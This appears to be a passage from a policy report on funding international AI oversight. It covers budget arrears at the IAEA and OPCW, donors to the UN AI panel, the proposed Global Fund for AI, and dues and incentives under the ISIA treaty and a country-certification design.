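The United States and China together account for about 45 per cent of the agency's annual budget, or roughly $250 million, by APLN's figures. That is about the most they could have owed for 2026, excluding older debts. If both had paid nothing and every other member had paid in full, that year's dues would have lasted until about 20 July. Many smaller members were in fact late as well, but two governments can cause most of a crisis this size by themselves.

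The secretariat had already saved money, including on staff benefits, and had moved to contain the cost of health insurance for retired staff. The EU described the savings on benefits as a response to the frozen budget, so the agency would have needed at least some of these cuts even if every member state had paid on time. The EU also worried that the changes to health insurance might make it harder to recruit and keep specialists.

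The agency kept operating after mid-August, but Carlson and Tilemann still described the crisis as ongoing in September, when the agency's members met in Vienna. In October, Stricker (2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that two leading non-proliferation agencies were affected, although the State Department had said both directly advanced American security. The two agencies were probably the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

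The OPCW's crisis had worsened by the end of the year. In November, its new head told members that a quarter of its $91 million annual budget was missing, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. By October, the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution. The organisation had used up an €8 million reserve and planned to pause operational activities in December, including work in Syria partly funded by voluntary contributions.

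The IAEA did not reach a lasting solution in December. Its secretariat had proposed raising the working capital fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, but talks on how to do that were not due until 2027.

### Why the largest payers pay late

Carlson and Tilemann call the American and Chinese delays "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's priorities. They cite no decision that either government changed this way, but earlier events make the suspicion reasonable.

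In September 2023, the United States owed the agency €77 million and China owed €60 million, according to Bloomberg's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Risks Running Out of Money on US, China Standoff*. The two countries were then at odds over Japan's release of treated water from Fukushima and Australia's plan to buy nuclear-powered submarines, both of which involved the agency. While Grossi was warning that work could stop within a month, China circulated a diplomatic note saying that Western nations risked privatising the agency. The timing suggests that the unpaid money may have been linked to these disputes, but Bloomberg reported no demand from either government in return for paying.

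Evidence from Washington shows more clearly how funding can be used against a particular inspection task. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recorded that the agency needed another $10.6 million a year to monitor the nuclear deal with Iran, and that some members of Congress wanted to block funding for that work. They opposed the deal itself, and cutting off money for inspections was an obvious way to attack it.

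The other explanation is that governments pay late because of how they budget at home. The United States has often paid a calendar year's dues from the money Congress approves for the fiscal year that starts that October. Bloomberg noted that Washington tended to pay the IAEA towards the end of the year. China usually pays the UN in instalments, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments*.

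The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which has no weapons inspectors, offers one way to compare the explanations. It uses almost the same scale and bills its members partly in dollars and partly in euros. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) shows that neither the United States nor China had paid anything for the year by the end of May 2026. By the end of August, China had paid its whole euro bill and 61 per cent of its dollar bill, according to the FAO. The United States and Britain had paid nothing for 2026, and the United States also owed more than a year's dues from earlier years.

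The similarity suggests that anger over nuclear inspections is not the main cause, but it does not show that the American delays are just a matter of accounting. The Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025 and demanded sweeping changes in exchange for its support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). Congress's 2026 funding bill also withholds 10 per cent of the contribution to the UN or any UN agency until the State Department certifies, among other things, that the agency is acting against anti-Israel bias, according to Jewish Insider's *2026 State Dept. funding bill leverages U.S. funding to combat antisemitism* (2026). The IAEA is legally independent of the UN, so the condition may not apply to it.

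The American delays therefore seem to result from a general campaign against international organisations, as well as an old habit of paying late. The evidence on China is weaker. China's payments to the FAO fit a habit of paying in instalments, but Mint's *The UN is going broke as the US and China withhold billions* describes both countries' delays at the UN as part of a struggle for control, and instalments can also serve that purpose.

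A large contributor can gain influence without demanding anything, because the agency's leaders know it might not pay. In August 2026, Grossi said he did not find it "illogical" that Washington was withholding money from the UN, although he added that dues were an obligation, the Russian state news agency TASS reported in *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. He was then running for UN Secretary-General, and the United States can veto any candidate, so his remark may have had more to do with the campaign than with the IAEA's finances.

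An AI body would be in a weaker position than the IAEA. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, so the non-proliferation treaty does not require them to accept the inspections it imposes on most other members, though they accept some voluntarily. They are the IAEA's largest payers, but they have relatively little to fear from its inspectors. At an AI body, the same two states would probably be the largest payers and also have the most developers under inspection. Each would then have a stronger reason to withhold money than it has at the IAEA.

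### Whether inspections suffered

No published evidence links a cancelled nuclear inspection to the cash crisis. The most visible loss of inspections in 2026 was in Iran, where the agency stopped all in-field verification in February because of the military conflict, as Grossi told the IAEA board in June. Inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. They had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025, and more money would not have got them into the sites.

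The accounts also suggest that work continued in 2025. The agency used 99.8 per cent of its regular budget that year, slightly more than in 2024, even though many dues were outstanding. But a fully spent budget can still be too small to cover every useful inspection.

Bloomberg wrote in 2023 that arrears were "undercutting the work" of inspectors, and Carlson and Tilemann mention the cost of rescheduling activities or failing to deliver them, but neither gives an example of a missed inspection. Any damage could be hard to see from outside. An agency short of cash could keep sending inspectors out but delay laboratory equipment or leave posts vacant, and the effect on its ability to catch a cheating state might take years to appear.

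Late payments might harm an AI body's inspections sooner than they harm the nuclear agency's. If the body rented computing power by the month, a missed payment could stop evaluations almost at once. It would need to pay for computing in advance or own enough machines to finish the tests it had started.

### What would have helped

A larger reserve would have helped, but the proposed increase is modest. One-twelfth of the regular budget is about €36 million, less than a third of what members owed at the end of 2025. The agency would need about €190 million to get through a full year without American and Chinese money.

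Raising that sum would bring back the original problem, because members pay into the working capital fund through advances that fall due in the same way as their annual dues. If the two largest payers withheld their advances as well, a fund with a €190 million target would start with about €105 million. An AI body should therefore collect most of its reserve before it opens, while its founders are still keen to see it succeed.

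The organisation could also keep money it does not spend. In June 2026, the UN General Assembly changed a rule that had forced the UN to return unspent funds to members even while it was short of cash. The change is a four-year trial. A similar change would do little for the IAEA, which spends nearly its whole budget, but a new AI body might have sizeable surpluses in its first years while it was still hiring.

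Earlier deadlines could address delays caused by national budget calendars. If the IAEA asked for each year's dues in the preceding October, the United States could pay from newly approved money, and the agency would receive it before the year began. To make the switch, Congress would have to fund two contributions in one year. An organisation that has not yet billed its members could adopt the earlier deadline at almost no cost.

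Financial penalties would be weaker. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, charges annual interest of 3 per cent on late contributions from the fourth month and 6 per cent from the seventh. At those rates, an unpaid American bill of €107 million at the IAEA would accrue about €4 million in interest by the end of the year. This might persuade a finance ministry to pay sooner, but a government withholding the whole bill for political reasons could refuse to pay the interest too.

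The World Trade Organization (WTO) penalises debtors sooner than the IAEA does. After a year of arrears, a member can no longer chair WTO bodies or receive formal documents. The United States reached that stage in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Trump administration pauses financial contributions to WTO*. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* that the country later fell behind again and that the WTO planned to cut spending by about 10 per cent. Faster penalties at the IAEA would probably have had little effect on the same government.

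A lower cap on any one state's share would have reduced the damage whatever the reason for the delay. If the United States and China each paid no more than 15 per cent, their combined share of the IAEA's budget would fall from about 45 per cent to 30. If both then failed to pay for a year, the agency would be short by less than four months' spending. The other members' bills would rise by about 27 per cent. Japan and Germany could afford this but might resent it, because the two states receiving the discount have larger economies and pay less reliably.

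The limit would also conflict with charging states according to their computing power, which would increase the American and Chinese shares. An AI body could resolve this by using a capped scale for salaries, inspections and other fixed costs, and charging separately for each model it evaluated. A state that withheld its evaluation fees could then delay tests of its own developers' models, but the body could still pay its inspectors.

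## The UN's AI panel, the proposed AI fund and voluntary money

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no assessed contributions of its own. Its 40 members summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report. The panel is much weaker than the proposed oversight body because it can't set standards or inspect developers. But it is an early test of how governments pay for a global AI institution without agreed dues, and so far they have relied on borrowed staff and gifts.

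### Borrowed staff and four donors

The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 without giving it a budget. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates", so member states pay nothing extra. The assembly also encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, and it did not exclude AI developers.

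Panel members have to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the only condition on gifts is that they are public. An early draft from the United Nations (2025) invited contributions without that condition, which negotiators had added by the United Nations draft of 24 June 2025.

The panel has met this condition only in part. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), five researchers at Umeå University complained that the UN report gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate cash from help in kind. They did not take this as evidence that donors had captured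 the panel. But outsiders cannot tell whether the four gave similar sums or one paid for nearly everything.

No budget or staff count for the panel appears to be public either. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel explains only where the staff come from. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates them, and some belong to the ITU and UNESCO. Because the panel borrows staff, its recorded cost could be lower than Curl's minimum of $5 million a year for such a body.

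The digital office was short of staff from the start. When member states approved it in December 2024, they followed their budget advisers and refused ten new posts that the Secretary-General had requested, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. The UN's first budget proposal for 2026 included more money for the office, but the UN then cut planned spending across the Secretariat. The final budget was $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, with almost 19 per cent fewer posts, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. It is unclear whether the office kept any of the increase.

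The panel's members took office in February 2026 and had a report ready in July despite the shortage. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* had questioned whether the UN's AI bodies were financially sustainable, since all UN work depends on member states and above all on the United States. For the panel, this risk is mostly indirect, because American arrears reduce the money for the UN staff who help it, while the donations come from elsewhere. The greater uncertainty may be the General Assembly's review in 2027, when it can decide whether the panel continues, so a donor considering a five-year grant has no assurance that the panel will last that long.

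The United States let the assembly create the panel by consensus but objected once it had members. An American representative, quoted by the Inquirer, said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection of the 40 members was not transparent. The panel has no authority over AI, and two of its members are American. The United States will probably object more strongly to paying for a body that can order tests than it did to this panel, which summarises research.

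### A fund for access to AI

A separate UN proposal involves far more money, but none of it is meant for oversight. In July 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a report on voluntary funding to help poorer countries use AI, titled *Formules novatrices de financement volontaire aux fins du renforcement des capacités* in French (United Nations, 2025). Its main proposal is a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion.

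The report sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little computing power and few specialists. The fund would help a group of these countries reach tier 1 over two to four years. Tier 1 countries have some computing power in their universities or ministries and are trying out AI in areas such as health and farming. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* quotes the aim as an "irreducible minimum capacity" in skills, computing, data and models.

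If all 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable took part, $1 billion would give each about $11 million. Some of the money would train officials and regulators, who could then contribute more to talks on international standards. But the fund would not pay for testing frontier models or inspecting data centres, so a government could give generously to it without paying for any oversight.

Grants from governments and foundations would provide most of the fund's money. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. His precedent is the levy on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health organisation Unitaid since 2006, or only about $130 million a year. Passengers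 in countries such as France must pay that levy, whereas companies could stop their donations whenever profits fell.

Cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar small donations on their transactions. Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants, although loans suit the poorest countries least, because AI projects there are unlikely to earn enough to repay them.

The most useful idea for an oversight body is to raise money from bonds backed by donors' pledges. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, has done this through a separate finance facility. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, which manages the facility, sells the bonds, and Gavi gets the proceeds immediately. The donors' later payments repay the investors. According to the UN report, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the facility's first five years.

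If governments pledged $100 million a year for ten years and investors wanted 4 per cent interest, bonds backed by those pledges would raise about $811 million at once. The remaining $189 million or so would go to investors as interest. On the same terms, an oversight body could raise the $196 million in start-up costs from the worked budget with pledges of about $24 million a year. Donors could refuse to pledge at the start, but they could not legally withdraw after an unwelcome finding. However, the pledges would have to be unconditional, and governments might not want to commit that firmly to a body with no track record.

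Guterres also proposed debt swaps, in which a creditor cancels a debt if the borrower spends an equivalent sum on AI infrastructure and training. This frees money only if the borrower would otherwise have repaid the debt, since a country that was going to default would have to find new money for the AI spending. Grants could also reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies, but according to the report, this would probably work only after a country has basic AI capacity.

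Companies could also contribute in kind, by offering computing or training at cost or at a discount in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. This is partly marketing, which may be acceptable in a programme to spread the use of AI, but an oversight body could not accept the same arrangement from a developer whose models it tests.

The AI fund could pay countries as they met agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. But a tier 0 country might need some of the money in advance, because it could not afford to train specialists before receiving the grant.

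No government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged money to the AI fund since the UN report. In February, Guterres (2026) was still appealing for such a fund in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*. Much larger sums have been announced for other purposes, including a planned $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. According to the UN report, several such announcements did not clearly identify the source of the money, and 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might not benefit from them.

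### Foundations as founders

Foundations could, in principle, start an oversight body faster than governments. In September 2024, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. In it, Harris and Deb (2024) asked one or more philanthropists to give "tens of millions of dollars" for the proposed institution's first three years. The UN could take it over afterwards, or earlier if it was ready.

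The institution would gather 50 to 60 experts in one place to help legislators write compatible AI laws, design a licensing system that governments could adopt, and develop guidelines for testing models before release. They would have no power to inspect developers or certify models.

Harris and Deb did not itemise the cost. If the gift was $30 million, the institution would have $10 million a year, or about $180,000 for each of 55 experts, including travel and meetings. That is less than half what the worked budget allows for a technical specialist, so the institution could probably hire policy experts more easily than people who test frontier models. It also could not afford everything on Harris and Deb's list, which includes building a global version of a planned American computing service for researchers. Curl put the estimated cost of the American version at $2.6 billion over six years.

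Harris and Deb thought existing donors could easily pay for the institution. By their rough count, American foundations gave at least $300 million to AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That is around $17 million a year for governance, so an institution costing $10 million a year would have needed more than half of it. They considered their count a minimum, and one very rich donor could pay the full $10 million a year. But such a gift might partly replace money for the civil society groups they also wanted foundations to support.

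The argument for speed is that AI develops faster than governments can negotiate, and that no government wants to restrain its own companies first. A foundation can approve a grant before either problem is solved. Later events partly support this argument, since the UN panel started work about 17 months after the proposal came out and does hardly any of the tasks that Harris and Deb wanted done urgently.

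Legitimacy is harder to secure with money. Harris and Deb agreed that the institution would need a democratic mandate in the long run, which is why they called it interim, and they wanted limits on its funders' power. But even a temporary body would choose staff and write the first test methods, and the UN would inherit many of those decisions. The American complaint about the panel shows how easily a government can reject experts it did not choose. Experts appointed by a foundation would be easier to dismiss than the panel's 40 members, whom the UN picked from more than 2,600 applicants and the General Assembly appointed.

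Philanthropic funding also raises the question of which philanthropists would be in charge. Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network when he and Harris wrote the proposal, and the network's fund later became one of the panel's four donors. This overlap shows how few organisations pay for this kind of work, though it doesn't discredit their argument. Foundation money seems suitable for developing test methods that any government can examine and reject, but it would be a poor basis for certification, because those decisions bind companies and other countries rely on them.

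Past giving also offers little reason to expect philanthropists to replace governments. Harris and Deb's main precedent is the media owner Ted Turner, who promised the UN $1 billion in 1997 while the United States was withholding more than that in dues. Turner originally wanted to pay off the American debt, but his money went instead to UN causes through a new foundation, with a UN office to supervise its use. The gift paid for useful programmes and attracted other donors, but the United States still owed its dues.

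### Which gifts an oversight body could accept

The World Health Organization (WHO) relies much more on gifts. Voluntary contributions made up more than 75 per cent of its annual budget, Curl reported in 2024. In 2018 and 2019, the Gates Foundation gave it $531 million, second only to the United States' $893 million, according to Harris and Deb. The US contribution was about 15 per cent of the budget, so the foundation's share was around 9 per cent.

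This money lets the WHO do far more than its dues would pay for, but critics say it also makes the organisation too eager to please its donors. Curl mentions the suspicion that the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an international emergency because it feared losing Chinese contributions. That is hard to prove, because the WHO also needed China's cooperation to learn about the outbreak and so had a reason to avoid offending it even without the contributions. An AI body would have the same worries about losing money and cooperation from any country with frontier developers.

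Curl concluded that an AI organisation should be able to do its core work even if all voluntary contributions stopped. For the oversight body, this would mean applying the nuclear agency's rule on inspections to evaluations and certificates, and using voluntary money only for training, research and occasional reports.

Even then, the body would need rules on earmarking. Curl recommends three from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. A project should have a minimum number of donors, no donor should pay more than a fixed percentage of a programme's budget, and the organisation should decide in advance which restrictions it will accept. For example, it might let a donor limit its gift to vaccines, but not to coronavirus vaccines made in the donor's own country. Curl's summary doesn't include figures for the minimum or the cap.

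These rules limit a donor's influence, but they do not exclude the companies under inspection. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) went further. They proposed an international body to watch for AI systems escaping human control. After interviewing 14 experts, they argued that the body should be independent of frontier developers, and that lasting money from outside the industry would help more than any other structural change. Foundations could fund the body at first. The conclusion rests on judgement, since nobody has yet compared such a body with one that takes industry money.

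The same reasoning applies to donated computing, which a developer could withdraw as easily as cash. The developer might also learn which tests the body was running. A strict ban would mean giving up the $40 million a year the body could save by testing on developers' machines.

Suppose the oversight body applies these rules together when seeking $40 million in gifts for a programme to design new tests. It requires at least five donors and caps each donor's share at 20 per cent, or $8 million. Donors may choose a field of research, but not a country, company or result. The body accepts no money or computing from developers. The numbers and donors are invented.

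| Donor | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government A | $12 million, unrestricted | Fails the cap, but could give $8 million |
| Government B | $6 million, only for testing a rival country's models | Fails because the restriction names a country |
| Government C | $5 million, for tests of cyberattack ability | Passes |
| Foundation D | $7 million, unrestricted | Passes |
| Foundation E | $4 million, unrestricted, from a fund that mostly holds one developer's shares | Passes Daugirdas's rules but has a conflict of interest |
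| Developer F | $3 million, unrestricted | Fails the ban on developers' money |
| Developer G | Computing worth $3 million | Fails the ban on developers' computing |

Foundation E is the difficult case. It is legally separate from the developer, but a failed test could reduce the value of the foundation's shares in the developer. The body should probably refuse the gift, or at least wait to accept it until the foundation has sold most of those shares.

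Without Foundation E, the body could accept $20 million from three donors. But the programme would have too few donors, and if it shrank to $20 million, each donor's share would double. Government A would pay 40 per cent of the cost, and even Government C, with the smallest gift, would exceed the cap. If the body applied the rules strictly, it would have to cancel the whole programme.

Member states could rescue the programme by adding $20 million from assessed contributions, which would increase the $185 million annual budget by about 11 per cent and bring each gift within the cap. The programme would still be two donors short of the minimum, but two token gifts would satisfy that rule, and it does little to limit a large donor's influence. The cap is more useful, and if gifts are the only income, a 20 per cent cap already requires at least five donors.

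The UN panel would fail the same test. It has four named donors, so at least one must have provided a quarter or more of the donated money. Tucker and colleagues want governments to pay into a common pool, so that no country's gift pays for a particular piece of work. They also want to separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, because the digital office has its own policy aims. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the science and that nobody at the UN has to approve the findings.

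A pool would remove the earmarks, but the panel could still depend heavily on one donor. A 20 per cent cap may be too strict for a panel that only summarises research, because the panel would have had to refuse some of the little money on offer. Publishing each donor's contribution would be much easier, and would show which donor the panel relied on most.

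## Two designs for an AI body and the states that might refuse to pay

Two detailed designs for an oversight body would restrict countries' AI programmes, which neither the UN panel nor the proposed AI fund would do. One is a draft treaty whose agency would inspect data centres and stop the largest training runs. In the other, an organisation would certify whole countries, and its members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries. Both designs leave gaps on funding and larger gaps on liability. But the dues would be so small compared with what AI companies spend that a government refusing to join would probably have a reason other than cost.

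### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. The treaty's drafters offer it as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law, so its omissions are less significant than they would be in a government's text.

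The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Member states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²³ that refines an existing model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state would have to notify the agency beforehand, submit the training code and give supervised access to the data. The agency could order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no approval.

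These limits are low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the plan, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would therefore end frontier development, possibly for decades.

The agency would enforce the ban by tracking chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility under the agency's continuous monitoring. States would have 120 days to move their clusters into such facilities. The agency would also track new chips from the factory and could ban research into more efficient training. If it had credible information about a hidden site, it could call a challenge inspection, and the host state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

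An Executive Council of 15 states would approve these inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so eight votes in a full council could send inspectors into the United States or China. The inspected state could still reject individual inspectors. A Conference of all members, with one vote each, would adopt the budget. Scher and colleagues later replaced the 15-seat council with one made up of the United States and China, which could admit other states over time.

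Member states would fund ISIA's regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling that the Executive Council sets. They could also contribute voluntarily to AI safety research and to helping each other use safe AI. Like the nuclear agency, ISIA would therefore not depend on voluntary contributions for its inspections.

None of the treaty's 15 articles covers start-up money, a reserve or arrears. This is a serious gap because a reported training run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline by giving notice, but if it could not pay its reviewers, it would have to keep extending deadlines or let through runs that nobody had checked.

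The articles also contain no rule on immunity or compensation, although the treaty creates new ways to cause damage. Owners would have to switch off chips whose use the agency could not verify, and would apparently bear the loss. As a last resort, member states could sabotage or bomb a data centre they believed was being used to develop superintelligence. If they hit the wrong building, the council could reprimand them or restrict their AI work, but no article would require them to compensate the owner or the families of the dead. Victims of an accident involving a model the agency had approved would have to rely on the general rules of international responsibility, and would face the difficulties that the Heron case showed.

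### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a less intrusive design. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. It would certify countries and leave developers to national regulators.

Trade rules would make the certificate valuable. Members would bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. If a carmaker used a driving model from an uncertified country, for example, it could not sell those cars in any member state. Members could also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified countries. In the strictest version, a country would have to adopt these trade rules to get a certificate, so every new member would increase the pressure on non-members.

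The standards could require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Companies could therefore get a licence to train models with amounts of compute that ISIA would ban outright.

This design would probably be cheaper than ISIA because national regulators would do most of the inspecting. It would also keep foreign officials away from most companies' secrets. If a state had no regulator and asked for help, the organisation could monitor its developers directly, which would let poorer countries join at low cost.

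In their chapter on the organisation, Trager and colleagues give no budget or formula for dues. They suggest that a group of like-minded states could invest in creating it, but leave open whether it should be a UN agency, a private non-profit or a partnership between governments and companies. A UN agency could charge its members dues, while a non-profit would have to raise money from fees or donors.

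The legal form would also affect liability. Suppose the organisation certified country A, whose regulator then skipped the test on Heron, and country B let Heron in because of A's certificate. The hospital in B could blame both A's regulator and the organisation's auditors, who failed to notice that the regulator was careless. A foreign regulator can often claim immunity in B's courts, and a UN agency almost certainly could. A private non-profit normally could not, so the hospital could at least sue it, although the non-profit might have little money.

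Trager and colleagues recommend new national laws to make developers liable, because existing American law has significant limitations. They do not explain what the organisation would owe if it wrongly certified a country.

### Dividing $300 million

Suppose either body costs $300 million a year. This is more than the $185 million in the worked budget because both designs cover more than model evaluation. The table shows what each state would pay under the UN scale and what it would pay if the cost were split by share of the world's frontier computing power. The computing shares are assumptions, because governments have no agreed count of AI chips.

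| State | UN scale | Dues | Assumed share of computing | Dues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $66 million | 70% | $210 million |
| China | 20% | $60 million | 15% | $45 million |
| Japan | 7% | $21 million | 2% | $6 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | $17 million | 1% | $3 million |
| Britain | 4% | $12 million | 2% | $6 million |
| All others | 41.3% | $124 million | 10% | $30 million |

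The computing scale charges the states whose developers create most of the risk and most of the work. Together, the United States and China would pay 85 per cent instead of 42, though China's bill would fall because it has fewer advanced chips. States would also have a reason to undercount their chips. ISIA's register of clusters, which members would update every 90 days, would help limit this, but it would not exist when the founders sent the first bills. The founders would also have to decide who pays for chips that a company in one country rents in another.

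A ceiling would undo most of the change. If each state's share were capped at 25 per cent of the budget, the United States and China would each pay $75 million, and the remaining states, which together have only 15 per cent of the computing, would have to cover the other half. Japan would pay $20 million, almost the same as on the UN scale. If the two scales were averaged without a ceiling, the United States would pay $138 million and China about $53 million.

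Even the highest American bill is small compared with the industry's spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, much of it on AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate, they spend $66 million in about 48 minutes and $210 million in about two and a half hours.

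ISIA might cost much more than $300 million. If it had to watch 1,000 facilities with five inspectors each, at $200,000 per inspector, it would need $1 billion a year for inspectors alone. The American share on the UN scale would then be $220 million, which is still less than three hours of the four companies' spending.

Delay is far more expensive than the dues. If the $725 billion should earn 10 per cent a year, each month without earnings would cost about $6 billion, or 90 times the American dues on the UN scale. This estimate is crude because it ignores both the sales of existing models that could continue during a pause and any loss of military or commercial advantage. The power to delay therefore seems a much bigger obstacle than the dues. Even low dues may go unpaid, however. The United States has fallen behind on sums it could easily afford, including its dues to the nuclear agency.

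### When a state would join

A state that cared only about its own interests would join if its expected gain from lower risk exceeded its dues plus its expected cost of delay:

r × L > D + (q × m × c)

Here, r is how much the state lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by joining, L is what that catastrophe would cost the state, and D is the state's dues. The cost of delay is the yearly chance of a pause order (q) times the length of the pause in months (m) times the cost of each month (c).

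Suppose a state with large developers would lose $5 trillion in a catastrophe, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the body orders a six-month pause. Each month of the pause costs the state $6 billion if its rivals must pause too, so the expected cost of delay is $3.6 billion a year. The monthly cost doubles if joining would give rivals a lead or make the state give up its own chance to pull ahead. All the probabilities and losses are invented.

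| Situation | Gain from lower risk | Dues | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals join only if this state does | $7 billion | $66 million | $3.6 billion | +$3.3 billion |
| Same, with dues on the computing scale | $7 billion | $210 million | $3.6 billion | +$3.2 billion |
| Same as the first row, with a pause twice as likely | $7 billion | $66 million | $7.2 billion | −$0.3 billion |
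| Same as the first row, but the government thinks joining cuts risk half as much | $3.5 billion | $66 million | $3.6 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| Rivals join whatever this state does | $3 billion | $66 million | $7.2 billion | −$4.3 billion |
| Rivals stay out whatever this state does | $2 billion | $66 million | $7.2 billion | −$5.3 billion |

Tripling the dues hardly changes the result, and the state would still refuse in each of the last four rows if the dues were waived. Its decision depends on its beliefs about risk, pauses and rivals.

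Free-riding arises when the state's rivals will join whether or not it does. Their restraint is worth $4 billion a year to the state even if it stays outside, so in deciding whether to join, it counts only the $3 billion that its own restraint would add. Staying outside also lets it overtake its rivals while they wait. If every state reasons this way, none joins, although all would be better off if they joined together.

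Small states free-ride on dues instead. Suppose a country with no frontier developers would lose $50 billion in the same catastrophe. If the large states' restraint lowers the yearly risk by 0.14 percentage points, as in the first row, the body is worth $70 million a year to this country. But the country's own membership adds nothing to safety, so it can stay out, save perhaps $1 million and keep the same protection. If every state except the United States and China did this, a body funded on the UN scale would lose 58 per cent of its income.

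ISIA's ban on large training runs would be permanent, so the delay would cost about $72 billion a year on these assumptions. To accept that, a state would have to believe that joining cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by more than 1.4 percentage points. Readers who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares would easily accept this, since the disaster they fear would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Under the certification scheme, a state's own regulator would order most delays. That makes joining less risky for the state's industry, but a lenient regulator would reduce the gain in safety.

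### What the United States and China have said and done

President Donald Trump has publicly rejected the powers that both designs need. On 19 November 2026, he told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence, and that "we won't allow that to happen", according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the word as "robust" instead of "globalist", which would also cover strict rules at home. He objects to control in both versions, and his threat to prevent it suggests that his government might pressure other countries that tried to create such a body.

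At home, the administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Such an accord needs no international budget and gives other governments no right to check the results.

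Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

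These plans come closest to collecting reports, the cheapest of the four powers an oversight body might have, and the two governments would share the reports only with each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need some dedicated technical staff. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

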